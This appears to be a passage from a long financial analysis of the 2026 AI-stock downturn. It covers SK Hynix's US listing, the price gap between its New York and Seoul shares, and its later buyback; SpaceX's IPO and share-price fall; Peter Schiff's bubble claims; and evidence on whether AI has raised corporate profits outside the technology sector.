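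Price was part of China's appeal. An index of large Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong traded at about 8.9 times expected profit, compared with 13 for MSCI's Asian index. Mark Davids, who runs emerging-market and Asia-Pacific shares at JPMorgan Asset Management, said investors could also bet on AI in China without depending on TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, because US export controls had pushed the country to build its own chip industry around companies such as Huawei and Semiconductor Manufacturing International.

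Hong Kong shares were strong in early July, when Alibaba gained more than 13% and Tencent more than 4%. But Hong Kong and mainland Chinese shares weakened with the rest of Asia on July 17. On July 28, the STAR 50, an index of companies on Shanghai's technology board, was down as much as 6%, according to a 每日经济新闻 headline. That was a bigger loss than the Nikkei's. Investors sold Chinese chipmakers on the same day as chipmakers elsewhere, even though the Chinese companies may have separate customers and suppliers.

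The case for India is mostly that few of its large companies depend on AI spending. JPMorgan Asset Management was looking there and to China to rely less on the three chipmakers. But India made up only 11% of the index, too little to protect investors who held the whole fund. If the three chipmakers fell 30%, Indian shares alone would have to rise by more than 80% to offset the loss.

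## Did SK Hynix's US listing mark the top?

SK Hynix's US listing came too late to mark the top. The company's Seoul shares set their record close on June 22 and had already fallen by a quarter when the US shares started trading on July 10. The listing was still a good moment to sell, because the Seoul shares had lost another 43% by December 4.

### What SK Hynix sold

On July 9, SK Hynix priced 177.9 million American depositary shares (ADSs) at $149 each and raised $26.5 billion, according to its *Prospectus* (2026). An ADS is a US-traded security that represents a foreign company's share or a fraction of one, and ten SK Hynix ADSs equal one Seoul share. The company issued 17.79 million new shares for the sale, about 2.5% of the company. It was the largest US share sale by a foreign company, ahead of Alibaba's in 2014. Only SpaceX's sale in June 2026 had raised more in the United States.

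Investors ordered more than seven times as many ADSs as were on offer, according to a Reuters source cited in AsiaOne's *SK Hynix shares jump in marquee US debut as AI euphoria persists* (2026). That overstates demand somewhat, since investors often ask for more than they want when they expect to get only part of an order. Three of the investors had said before the sale that they might together buy up to $7 billion of ADSs. One was Situational Awareness, the hedge fund that had to sell most of its shares three weeks later.

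SK Hynix raised the money for two plants in South Korea, a memory factory at Yongin and a chip-packaging plant at Cheongju, and for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It still had to spend about 57 trillion won on the plants and machines, and the sale brought in about 40 trillion.

### Two prices for one company

The ADSs opened at $170 on July 10 and closed at $168.01, a first-day gain of 12.8%, according to Fortune (2026). The 14% figure in some headlines was the gain at the opening price.

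The Seoul market had closed for the weekend by then. Yang, Hunter and Chauhan report in *SK Hynix plunges after Nasdaq debut as memory chip euphoria cools* that SK Hynix's Seoul shares fell 15.37% on Monday, July 13, their biggest one-day loss in nearly two decades. Each ADS represents a tenth of a Seoul share, so a Seoul close of 1,845,000 won is equivalent to 184,500 won per ADS, or $123 at 1,500 won to the dollar.

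| Time | Seoul price per ADS | New York price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9, when the ADSs were sold | $145.70 | $149.00 | 2% |
| July 10, closing prices | $145.30 | $168.01 | 16% |
| July 13, before New York opened | $123.00 | $168.01 (Friday's close) | 37% |
| July 13, early New York trading | $123.00 | $154.70 | 26% |

Much of the 37% gap was due to timing, because US investors had not yet been able to react to the fall in Seoul. But even after New York opened, US buyers were paying about a quarter more than Korean buyers for the same share of the company's profits. The gap then grew to as much as 51% and stood at 32% on July 23, according to McMillan (2026) in *SK Hynix’s 32% Mystery*.

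Traders normally close gaps like this through arbitrage, buying where the price is low and selling where it is high. On July 13 a trader would have liked to buy one Seoul share for $1,230, exchange it for ten ADSs and sell them for $1,547. If enough traders did this, they would push the Seoul price up and the New York price down until the profit disappeared.

Investors couldn't turn any more Seoul shares into ADSs, because SK Hynix had limited the number they could convert to 2.5% of the total, and the July sale had used up that allowance. They could exchange ADSs for Seoul shares more freely, but had no reason to swap a $155 security for one worth $123.

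A trader could still short the ADSs, buy Seoul shares and wait for the prices to meet, but could lose money if the gap widened first. If the Seoul price had stayed at $123 while the gap went from 26% to 51%, the trader would have lost $31 per ADS. Lee reports that shortly before the listing, the Swiss bank UBS advised clients to do the opposite, buying the ADSs and shorting the Seoul shares.

Sosnick (2026), in *A Quick Primer on ADRs and SKHY*, calls the gap a giant exception. He began his career trading on price gaps between foreign shares and their US versions, which even then were small and brief. TSMC is a closer comparison because it has similar limits on conversion. Its US shares were still 11.7% more expensive than its Taiwanese shares on July 23, almost 29 years after its US listing. McMillan expected SK Hynix's gap to narrow to around 10% eventually.

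Conversion between the two kinds of share was due to start at the end of July, up to a limit set by SK Hynix. By July 29 the gap had shrunk to 20% and the ADSs had fallen below $149, according to Kim (2026), in *SK Hanik ADR Arbitrage Calculations Have Changed… Impact of Cross-Conversion Remains Unclear*. Within three weeks, everyone who had bought in the offering and kept their shares was losing money.

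The gap is mild evidence for a bubble. Ten ADSs earn the same dividends as one Seoul share, apart from fees and taxes. At least one of the two prices was therefore far from a careful estimate of SK Hynix's future profits, but the gap doesn't show which one.

### Did the listing cause the fall of July 13?

Korean analysts called July 13 a case of "selling the news". Investors had bought SK Hynix shares because they expected the US listing to raise the price, and after the listing they had no further reason to hold them.

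The listing may also have pushed the Seoul price down directly. McMillan writes that institutions were selling Seoul shares to offset the ADSs they had just bought. Anyone who followed UBS's advice was also selling in Seoul.

Samsung Electronics is a useful check on these explanations because it makes the same products and had no US listing. It fell 10.7% that day. SK Hynix fell 4.7 percentage points more, a rough measure of the effect of factors particular to the company. The listing can explain only part of that gap, because a broker's warning about SK Hynix's profits and disappointment over its newest high-bandwidth memory also contributed. Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities, told Reuters that investors had expected shipments of that memory to rise from the second quarter, and that this didn't seem to have happened on a large scale.

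So the listing probably explains less than a third of SK Hynix's loss on July 13. Some investors could also have sold Samsung shares because of the listing, taking the record share sale as a warning about all memory companies.

### Why a record share sale might be a warning

Managers know more about their company than outside investors do. If they think its shares are worth $100, selling new ones at $150 benefits the existing owners at the buyers' expense, but they would be reluctant to sell at $60. A surge of new share sales may therefore mean that many managers think prices are too high.

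Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, made this argument on the day of the listing. He said that SK Hynix and its bankers saw "excessive valuations" and wanted to take advantage of them. Dan Coatsworth, head of markets at the investment platform AJ Bell, thought instead that strong demand for the ADSs implied that the memory rally "might have just taken a breath rather than peaked". The next trading day in Seoul was evidence against his view.

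Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler tested the idea on the whole US market in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000). For each year, they calculated the value of new shares as a fraction of all the new shares and debt that companies issued. From 1928 to 1997, the stock market tended to do badly in the year after this fraction was high. Sometimes the fraction predicted losses, which is hard to explain if investors price shares sensibly, since nobody should knowingly hold risky shares for a negative return. Baker and Wurgler concluded that companies time the market.

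Alexander Butler, Gustavo Grullon and James Weston disagreed in *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?* (2005), arguing that the pattern can appear even if managers can't predict anything. If companies issue more shares when prices rise and fewer when they fall, share sales will be heaviest just before the market drops. That peak is clear only in hindsight, because nobody could have known at the time that the latest rise was the last one.

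Baker, Wurgler and Ryan Taliaferro replied in *Predicting Returns with Managerial Decision Variables* (2006). Their simulations produced this false pattern, but it was much too small to explain the original result. That is a good answer to the statistical objection, but it doesn't make one company's share sale a useful signal, because the research is about share sales by all companies over a year.

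Borrowing can also offset the effect of a huge share sale on the ratio. If companies issue $100 billion of shares and $300 billion of debt in a year, the ratio is 25%. Adding SK Hynix's $26.5 billion raises it to about 30%, but if companies also borrow another $100 billion, it falls to 24%. AI companies were borrowing heavily in 2026, so record share sales needn't produce a high ratio.

The warning would be stronger if it were based on three enormous share sales together, by SpaceX in June, SK Hynix in early July and CXMT later that month. But records like SK Hynix's are also set in markets that keep rising. Alibaba's 2014 sale, the record that SK Hynix broke, came in the middle of a US bull market that lasted until 2020.

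### The dates

SK Hynix's highest closing price in Seoul was 2,919,000 won, which matches its market value on June 22.

| Date | What happened | Seoul close (won) | Change since June 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 | Record close | 2,919,000 | |
| July 3 | Last close before the final week of the sale | 2,425,000 | -17% |
| July 9 | SK Hynix priced the ADSs | 2,186,000 | -25% |
| July 13 | First Seoul close after the US debut | 1,845,000 | -37% |
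| August 19 | SK Hynix announced a share buyback | 1,500,000 | -49% |
| December 4 | | 1,250,000 | -57% |

The listing came 18 days after the record, so it can't have caused the turn in prices. Someone who believes in the signal might instead use the date of the public filing, June 24, when SK Hynix filed to raise up to 45.45 trillion won ($29.43 billion), according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix files to raise up to $29 billion*. That was much closer to the top, but Korean shares had already fallen sharply on June 23.

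SK Hynix's plan for a US listing long predated the peak. The company disclosed in December 2025 that it was considering one, and it filed confidentially with the US regulator on March 24, as The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Accelerates U.S. Listing... Evolving from K-Memory to Global AI Company* reports. At the time of the December disclosure, its shares had never closed above 651,000 won. An investor who sold then would have missed a rise of more than fourfold.

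The planned sale grew as the share price rose. In March the company wanted to raise 10 trillion to 15 trillion won, according to a Korea Economic Daily report cited in Bloomberg's *SK Hynix Weighs US Float to Raise Up to $10 Billion* (2026). In its June filing, it sought at least three times as much. Much of the increase came from the share price, which had more than doubled since the first quarter. SK Hynix had also said it would consider market conditions before deciding whether to go ahead, which suggests it was willing to wait for a good price.

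SK Hynix's sale of ADSs on July 9 was much better timed than the June 22 peak suggests. Its Seoul shares lost 1,669,000 won between June 22 and December 4, and 56% of that loss came after the company priced the ADSs. Baker and Wurgler's theory is about weak returns after share sales, not the exact day of a peak, and SK Hynix fits it well so far. But this is one company over five months, and shares in other memory companies also fell that summer even though those companies sold no new shares.

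### Did SK Hynix need the money?

The obvious reply to Hayes is that SK Hynix needed more factories to meet a real shortage of memory. Kwak Noh-jung, the company's chief executive, told Reuters that the industry was heading for its most severe shortage in 2027, and that demand would exceed what SK Hynix could make until well into the next decade. If he is right, selling a small part of the company to build more capacity is ordinary good management and doesn't show whether the shares are overpriced.

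SK Hynix's accounts don't support the claim that it needed investors' money to build. It made a net profit of 40.3 trillion won between January and March, about as much as it later raised in New York. At the end of June, before it had sold any ADSs, it had around 69 trillion won more cash than debt, according to Edaily. That was enough to pay for both plants and the machines, with 12 trillion won left over.

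SK Hynix wasn't in a hurry, either. It planned to spend about 32 trillion won by the end of 2027, including the cost of all the ultraviolet machines, and the rest by 2030. Construction at Yongin had started in February 2025, and the first clean room there was due to open in early 2027 with or without a US listing.

Memory companies do have a decent reason to raise money before they need it. Their profits can disappear within a year or two, and selling shares then becomes painful, but an unfinished factory still has to be paid for. Still, a company that raises cash in a boom to get through the next slump is betting that its share price will be lower then, which is close to Hayes's argument.

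Morningstar's *SK Hynix* gives a more convincing motive. The research firm expected that SK Hynix could pay for its plants from cash alone, and thought the company was selling shares mainly to raise its valuation. Korean memory shares had long been cheaper than American ones. At the time of the listing, SK Hynix traded at 5.8 times expected profit and Micron at about 7. At Micron's ratio, SK Hynix's shares would have been worth about 21% more.

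A US listing could narrow that difference by bringing in new buyers. Fortune (2026) reported before the sale that the listing would make it possible for SK Hynix to join US share indexes, and so to attract purchases by the funds that track them. One of those funds, which tracks the Nasdaq 100, had $482 billion in assets.

If SK Hynix listed in New York because its managers thought its Seoul shares were too cheap, the sale doesn't show that they thought memory shares were too expensive. They may have thought so anyway, since managers can consider their own shares cheap compared with Micron's and also suspect that Micron's are too expensive.

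SK Hynix's expansion gave investors a reason to sell. Jing Jie Yu, a Morningstar analyst, expected new capacity across the industry to push memory prices down in 2027 and 2028, and SK Hynix was raising money to build some of that capacity.

### Six weeks later, it gave the money back

On August 19 SK Hynix announced that it would spend 40 trillion won buying back and canceling its own shares, almost exactly the amount it had raised in July. The buyback was the largest in Korean corporate history, according to The Next Web's *SK Hynix will buy back $28.6bn of its own shares*.

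TechCentral.ie's *SK Hynix frees up around €25bn for share buyback* (2026) reports that the company planned to buy back 24.1 million shares by November 19. It would pay about 1.66 million won for each. In July it had sold 17.79 million new shares at roughly 2.24 million won each, so for about the same money it would cancel 6.3 million more shares than it had issued. The price difference on those 17.79 million shares comes to about 10 trillion won, a gain for the remaining shareholders.

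The market-timing theory predicts that companies will sell shares when the price is high and buy them back when it is low. SK Hynix gave the same reason for its buyback as the theory does, saying that its share price didn't reflect the company's true value. It is hard to explain why a company that urgently needed money for factories would buy back shares.

A less cynical explanation is that SK Hynix had always meant to pay out much of its profit. In November 2024 it adopted a policy of returning some of its spare cash to shareholders over three years, and the boom then produced far more cash than anyone expected. On this view, the US listing was meant to attract American investors, the buyback was meant to reward all shareholders, and the similar sums are mostly a coincidence. The managers also didn't need to foresee the July crash to profit from it. They sold the company's shares after a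 huge rise and bought them after a huge fall, and following a simple rule to do that would have worked as well as inside knowledge.

The listing did hurt the Seoul shares in one way that nobody seems to have foreseen. SK Hynix said little about returning money to shareholders with its July 29 results because of rules on the US offering, Money Today reports. The restriction ended in early August, and the board approved a 40 trillion won buyback soon afterward. The shares were up 6.9% in early trading the day after the announcement. If SK Hynix had been free to announce the buyback on July 29, its worst week might have gone differently.

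### Where the shares stood in December

The buyback stopped the decline only briefly. On December 4 SK Hynix fell 6.28% in Seoul to 1.25 million won after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026). That was 57% below the June record but almost twice the highest close of 2025.

Dollar investors lost a little less, because the won had strengthened from about 1,500 to 1,322.7 to the dollar. The Seoul price was equivalent to $94.50 per ADS, 37% below the $149 that buyers had paid in July. With the New York price 10% to 20% above Seoul's, an ADS would have cost about $104 to $113. The July buyers would have broken even only if the New York price had been 58% above Seoul's, a wider gap than even July's extreme.

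## What did SpaceX's fall show about AI stocks?

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, went public in June 2026 in the largest stock-market debut up to then. By early August its shares had lost more than half their peak value. The economist Peter Schiff took this as a sign that a bubble in AI stocks had popped. The fall is weak evidence of that, because the public could trade less than 5% of SpaceX's shares, and the price started falling while chip stocks were still climbing to a record. Schiff's better, underlying argument is that AI can succeed and people who buy AI stocks can still lose money.

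### Why a rocket company counted as an AI stock

SpaceX absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. SpaceX's AI unit makes the Grok chatbot and runs the social network X and the Colossus data centers. Most of the company's revenue and all of its profit come from its connectivity unit, mainly the Starlink satellite internet service, but most of its investment goes into AI.

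The table's figures up to March 2026 come from the prospectus SpaceX filed in May. The figures for April to June come from *SpaceX stock tumbles as earnings reveal 'enormous price of growth'* (Rogers, 2026) and Barchart.

| Period | AI capital spending | AI's share of all capital spending | AI operating loss | Connectivity operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.6 billion | 50% | $1.6 billion | $2.0 billion |
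| 2025 | $12.7 billion | 61% | $6.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $7.7 billion | 76% | $2.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $15.8 billion | 86% | $1.3 billion | $1.7 billion |

SpaceX's investors were also betting mostly on AI. The company told them that its potential markets were worth $28.5 trillion. Most of that was AI, according to Wang in *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75 billion IPO at $135 a share*, although many people saw xAI as lagging behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

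The AI unit's loss halved in the second quarter, probably in large part because SpaceX had begun renting computers to one of those competitors, Anthropic. Under contracts signed in May, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower rate for the first two months. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, the rent comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than the AI unit's total revenue of $2.6 billion from April to June. SpaceX therefore depends on demand for AI both because it develops its own and because it rents computers to another developer.

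### From $135 to $225 and back

On June 11 SpaceX sold 555.56 million shares at $135 each, which raised $75 billion and valued the company at $1.77 trillion. The Irish Times' *SpaceX’s AI splurge puts damper on debut earnings after IPO* (2026) gives a total of $86 billion because it includes extra shares sold through the banks running the offering. That total is about 640 million shares at $135 each, or 4.9% of the company.

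SpaceX's shares rose 19% on their first day and peaked at $225.64 on June 16, according to MoneyWeek's *SpaceX share price crashes back to earth following results*. Both the peak and the June 24 figure below are intraday prices.

| Date | Price | Compared with the offer price | Compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 16 | $225.64 | +67% | |
| June 24 | about $150 | +11% | -34% |
| July 20 | about $120 | -11% | -47% |
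| July 31 | $108.37 | -20% | -52% |
| August 4 | $125.33 | -7% | -44% |
| August 5 | $108.27 | -20% | -52% |
| November 27 | $127.44 | -6% | -44% |

SpaceX published its first results as a listed company after the market closed on August 4. Revenue was $7.81 billion, up 92% from a year earlier and above the $6.93 billion analysts expected. The net loss narrowed to $541 million. But capital spending was $18.4 billion, compared with forecasts of about $13 billion, and the company spent twice its revenue for the quarter on AI equipment.

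The next day the shares fell almost 14% to their lowest close up to then, Towfighi reported for CNN. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Fortune (2026) that they fell because AI spending was more than double what analysts had expected. That reasonably explains the one-day fall, but the shares had risen 16% in the two days before the results, and the fall put them back within ten cents of their July 31 close.

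According to *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026), analysts afterward raised their forecasts for both profit and capital spending. So investors lowered SpaceX's share price even though the business was growing faster than expected, because that growth was also costing more than expected.

### What Schiff claimed

On July 13, with SpaceX just above its offer price, Schiff asked on X whether "the bloom is coming off the AI rose" (Benzinga's *Peter Schiff Says SPCX's Decline Could Spell the End of AI Boom*). A week later the shares were at $121, 46% below their peak, and he posted that AI stocks were a bubble, though AI itself was not, and that the bubble "has likely already popped" (Benzinga's *Peter Schiff Says AI Stock Bubble Has Popped Amid SPCX's Decline*). On July 28 he added in another post that SpaceX's offering seemed to have marked the peak.

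In June, soon after SpaceX's first day of trading, the notes to *A Complete Meltdown Is Coming*, an episode of his show Schiff Radio, had already called the debut the peak of the bubble. The Philadelphia chip index set its record on June 22, so this was a very good call for chip stocks.

His account of the cause was less consistent. According to the summary of Schiff Sovereign's *The Debt, the AI Bubble, and Strategy’s Liquidity Crisis… It’s All Connected*, in May he expected rising interest rates to burst the bubble. On July 20 he instead credited competition from Kimi K3, the cheap Chinese model released three days earlier.

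### How a technology can succeed while its shareholders lose

AI can be a real advance even if AI stocks are a bubble. Shareholders receive only the profit left after customers, suppliers and competitors have taken their part of the gains, and their return also depends on what they paid for the shares.

Suppose investors buy an AI company for $300 billion. They expect that in five years customers will pay it to do 100 billion tasks a year. The technology turns out better than they hoped, and customers want twice as many tasks done. But other companies can do the same tasks, so the price per task falls.

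| Invented example, five years later | What investors expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 100 billion | 200 billion |
| Price per task | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| Sales | $100 billion | $80 billion |
| Profit as a share of sales | 30% | 10% |
| Profit | $30 billion | $8 billion |
| Value of the company at 20 times profit | $600 billion | $160 billion |

The investors expected to double their money and instead lost 47% of it. Customers benefited, because they now pay $80 billion for work that would have cost $200 billion at the expected price. Anyone who had bought the same company for $100 billion would have a 60% gain.

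There were signs of this kind of competition in 2026. According to Rapley, businesses were switching to cheaper Chinese models to contain costs. He adds that on the day of SpaceX's offering, the US government announced export controls on two of Anthropic's models. The government later lifted the controls, but foreign customers had learned that it could cut off their access, which gave them another reason to look elsewhere.

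The argument doesn't apply equally to all AI stocks, though. Competition among developers threatens Grok's profits, but most of what SpaceX spends on computing equipment is revenue for chipmakers and other suppliers. Those suppliers may gain from cheaper AI, as optimists argued after Kimi K3's launch, even as developers lose. SpaceX's shares were also much more expensive relative to revenue than Nvidia's. In *SpaceX's multi-billion-dollar wipeout is a reality check for the whole AI trade* (Randall, 2026), Christopher Della Fave of the investment bank Post Oak Group said that SpaceX had traded at 94 times its past year's revenue and Nvidia at about 23 times. He was describing SpaceX's peak, but 94 better fits the offer price, and the ratio at the peak was more than 150.

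Schiff made another claim that can't be tested by SpaceX's share price. In May he called the $1 trillion a year going into AI hardware a misallocation of capital, partly because he expected the processors to be obsolete within five years (Ehsan, 2026, *The $1 Trillion AI CapEx Bubble Is Hiding a Massive Capital Misallocation*). Shares can be overpriced even if the spending is sensible, but if the spending is wasted, the bubble probably extends beyond stocks.

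### Why SpaceX is a poor test

SpaceX's market value was unusually unreliable. At the peak, its publicly tradable shares were worth about $144 billion. Multiplying their price by all 13 billion shares valued the company at nearly $3 trillion, but its owners could never have sold the rest near that price. When few shares are available, the most enthusiastic buyers set the price, and pessimists find it hard to short the stock because there aren't many shares to borrow.

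SpaceX's losses looked bigger than they were because most of its shares couldn't yet be sold. Its market value fell by a record $772.8 billion between June and July, according to Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026). That is about $59 a share. Holders of the tradable shares lost only around $38 billion of it, and the rest was a paper loss for Musk and other owners who weren't yet allowed to sell.

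A lock-up keeps insiders from selling for a set period after an offering, so that their sales don't drive down the price. SpaceX's first big lock-up ended on August 6, when employees and early investors became free to sell 911.5 million shares, more than the 640 million already trading. Gary Black of The Future Fund had predicted that the price would drop below $135 when this happened. It fell below that level in July, as one would expect if investors sold before the insiders could.

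The shares rose 6.1%, to $114.92, on the day insiders got a chance to sell. An Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get a chance to sell* (2026), blamed the previous days' falls on expected insider selling. According to TIKR's *SpaceX Stock Drops Below IPO Price as Massive Insider Share Unlock Begins*, the price was back above $135 a few weeks later, but slipped below it again when another 319 million shares came out of lock-up. SpaceX hadn't cut its AI spending in those weeks, so the supply of shares seems to have mattered a good deal, though tech shares in general were also recovering in August.

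Della Fave also blamed supply, but he wrongly said in June that insiders had sold as soon as the stock went public. Most of them couldn't sell until August. He also called the drop to $150 a buying opportunity, but anyone who bought at that price still had a loss in late November.

Comparing SpaceX with other AI stocks is a better check. In June they diverged. By June 24 SpaceX shares were a third below their peak, while the chip index had set its record only two days earlier. July fits Schiff's view better, because SpaceX and chip stocks both fell heavily. In early August SpaceX diverged from the market again. The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,737 the day before SpaceX fell 14%, according to interactive investor's *SpaceX left behind as US stocks rally*. Microsoft and Amazon shares had also just jumped on the companies' results, despite their enormous spending on AI.

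Investors appeared to be choosing among AI companies rather than abandoning all of them. David Trainer, chief executive of the research firm New Constructs, said in CBS News' *Why SpaceX stock is falling despite strong revenue growth* (2026) that investors had begun to suspect that AI spending "might not work out for every firm".

Rapley suggested that huge offerings could also hurt other shares directly, by drawing money out of them. SpaceX raised $86 billion, less than 2% of what Nvidia alone was worth. The offering could have contributed to the fall in AI stocks, but probably not much.

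### Schiff's critics, and his record

Few well-known investors answered Schiff directly. Bill Ackman, who runs the hedge fund Pershing Square, came closest to a rebuttal. He called Microsoft, Amazon and Meta cheap, and said that if they were, one could argue the market wasn't expensive at all, according to Webull. But he didn't own SpaceX, because he found it too unpredictable. Steve Eisman, who became famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, complained in June that investors were buying the wrong AI stocks, according to *Big Short legend Steve Eisman says everyone is buying the wrong AI stocks* (Tully, 2026). His complaint implies that other AI stocks were worth buying. Both men could accept Schiff's view of SpaceX and still reject his conclusion about the rest.

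Schiff also predicted the housing crash, and his book *Crash Proof* came out in 2007, just before it. He has been predicting disasters ever since. His 2012 book *The Real Crash* argued that a worse crash was coming, but by August 2026 the S&P 500 had risen more than fivefold since then. Because he nearly always expects a crash, his warning is weak evidence that one is coming now.

Schiff also has a financial interest in the subject. He founded a gold dealer, SchiffGold, and IBTimes UK's *'AI Isn't a Bubble, AI Stocks Are'* (2026) identifies him as chief economist of Europac, a firm long known for investing clients' money in foreign shares and gold miners. People who lose faith in US technology stocks are likely customers for both firms. The notes to his June episode about the coming meltdown began with an invitation to research an investment in a copper and gold mine.

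## Was AI raising profits outside the technology industry?

By late 2026 AI was clearly raising profits at some of the companies that sell it, but there was little sign of higher profits at the companies that buy it. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, thought this gap could bring AI stocks down. His point was that AI might succeed too slowly for its shareholders, which differs from Schiff's point that they could lose money even if it succeeded.

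He made the argument on June 30, the last day of the record quarter for chip shares, in *AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector*. It got a lot of attention in July, as those shares fell.

Most potential customers for AI are ordinary businesses such as banks, hospitals and manufacturers. They will keep paying for it only if it is worth more to them than it costs. Slok calls them the S&P 493, meaning the S&P 500 without the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla). He wrote that the value of AI companies depends entirely on the promise that profit margins (the share of sales left as profit) will rise in the S&P 493.

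Software companies can put AI into their own products almost at once. Slok expected most other industries to take much longer, because they have to rework their processes, organize their data and satisfy regulators. Ford, for example, hired 350 veteran engineers to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that weren't working well (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*). Slok wrote that stock markets that expect instant profit growth will face a "painful repricing" if the jump in productivity takes "five years rather than five months".

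### What a five-year wait would cost

Suppose AI will eventually bring a company an extra profit of $100 a year forever, and investors demand a return of 10% a year. On the day the extra profit starts, it is worth $100 ÷ 0.10, or $1,000. With a discount rate of r and a wait of t years, its value today is:

(100 ÷ r) ÷ (1 + r)^t

At a 10% annual discount rate, the profit is worth $961 today if it starts in five months and $621 if it starts in five years. The delay cuts the value by 35%, even though the company eventually earns the same annual profit.

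| Discount rate | Starts in five months | Starts in five years | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,960 | $1,567 | 20% |
| 8% | $1,211 | $851 | 30% |
| 10% | $961 | $621 | 35% |
| 12% | $795 | $473 | 41% |
| 15% | $629 | $331 | 47% |

The size of the profit makes no difference to the percentage. Only the discount rate and the length of the delay matter.

A real delay could do more damage than this, because investors who wait years for a profit start to doubt that it will come. If they lower their estimate of the chance from 80% to 60%, the fall at a 10% discount rate is 52%. The fall would be smaller, at 19%, if the profit would have grown by 5% a year and companies that start late catch up completely. Most AI companies also make some money already, so only part of their value depends on the future payoff. If that part is half, a 35% fall in it takes 18% off the share price.

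Investors probably never expected the payoff within months. In an earlier note for Apollo, *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech*, Slok pointed out that analysts had barely changed their profit forecasts for the S&P 493 since April 2025, while their forecasts for the Magnificent Seven had risen significantly. He concluded that analysts generally expected no gain from AI outside technology. That is hard to reconcile with his claim in June that AI valuations rest entirely on such a gain. The forecasts may be too short-term to include it, since they usually cover a few years and share prices reflect profits expected over decades. Or investors may have expected businesses to keep buying AI without earning more from it, which is possible for reasons given below.

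The Philadelphia chip index had fallen about 29% by July 29, close to the 30% in the table's second row. This is probably a coincidence, because no figures on margins outside technology came out that month that would have made investors expect a longer wait.

### Flat margins

Rogelberg, citing the data Slok used, reports that the Magnificent Seven's profit margin rose from around 15% to 25% between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, while the margin for the S&P 493, the rest of the S&P 500, stayed around 10%. This period covers nearly the whole AI boom, since ChatGPT came out only a few months before it began.

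The comparison only roughly separates companies that sell AI from companies that buy it. Micron, AMD and Oracle belong to the S&P 493, while Apple and Tesla, which earn most of their money from phones and cars, belong to the Magnificent Seven. Memory makers' record profits should have raised the S&P 493's margin, so the trend at the other companies was slightly worse than the flat overall margin suggests.

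Slok (2026) examined the sectors outside technology in an August paper, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*. Margins were stuck near 6% at makers of consumer staples and near 8% at companies that sell less essential goods. Energy and materials companies had lost most of the gains they made in 2022 and 2023. He thought the few real improvements were probably an ordinary cyclical recovery. He concluded that the AI boom was showing up in "the sellers' margins, not the buyers'".

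Health care margins had halved since 2015. AI is very unlikely to be the reason, since companies used it little for most of that period, but whatever halved them would also have hidden a modest gain from AI. Slok's charts rule out a large, widespread rise in profits, but they can't show what margins would have been without AI. Comparing heavy users of AI with similar companies that use little of it would provide much better evidence.

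### Productivity rose, but probably for other reasons

US output per hour worked rose 2.5% over the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 1.6% a year over the previous two decades, according to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026). Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, wrote the analysis and found that AI was not yet driving the increase, although it looked like the gain that AI's supporters had promised.

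Output per hour can rise just because workers have more equipment. Economists also estimate growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output left over after accounting for growth in labor and capital. A common version gives labor a weight of about 0.7 and capital 0.3. If output grows 3%, hours worked 0.5% and capital 4%, output per hour rises by about 2.5%, but total factor productivity rises by only 1.45% (3 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 4). If AI is making the economy more efficient, total factor productivity should grow faster.

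AI was not raising profits outside the technology industry. Luck found in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that slower growth in labor inputs could account for the entire pickup in total factor productivity, and that technology's contribution was slightly negative. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of companies working their existing staff and machines harder, gave a similar result. Slok also cites this measure, so his and Luck's readings of the productivity data rest partly on the same evidence.

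Luck also found that growth in capital had slowed despite the investment boom. He thought this was hard to reconcile with heavy investment in technology that helps workers, unless the statistics badly mismeasure intangible capital, such as software and new ways of organizing work. If they do, the estimate of technology's contribution is unreliable too.

### What companies say about their own profits

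The consulting firm McKinsey surveys companies about AI every year. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), it received answers from 1,719 people between May 4 and June 8. They came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

| McKinsey survey, 2026 | Share of respondents |
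|---|---|
| AI has improved my own productivity | 80% |
| My organization is scaling AI up across the enterprise | 44% (38% in 2025) |
| AI has added something to operating profit | 37% (about the same in 2025) |
| AI accounts for at least 5% of operating profit, with a "significant" impact | about 6% (flat) |
| The running costs of AI have limited our use of it | about 20% |

More companies were using AI widely, but the share reporting any extra profit hadn't changed in a year. This supports Slok, and the firm that reported it advises companies on using AI, so it would presumably have liked a better result.

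However, the survey suggests that the payoff was above zero. Suppose AI raised profits by 20% at the 6% of companies that benefited most and by 4% at the other 31% that reported a gain. If all the companies were the same size, their total profit would be about 2.4% higher. A profit margin of 10% would become 10.2%, a change that would be hard to see on a chart. The survey is therefore compatible with the flat margins, and together they suggest a small gain at a minority of companies.

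All these answers are people's own estimates. An executive can't observe what the company would have earned without AI, and one who approved the spending has a reason to think it worked. Companies have also overestimated how quickly AI would change them. In the 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next year, about double the share that then reported a reduction.

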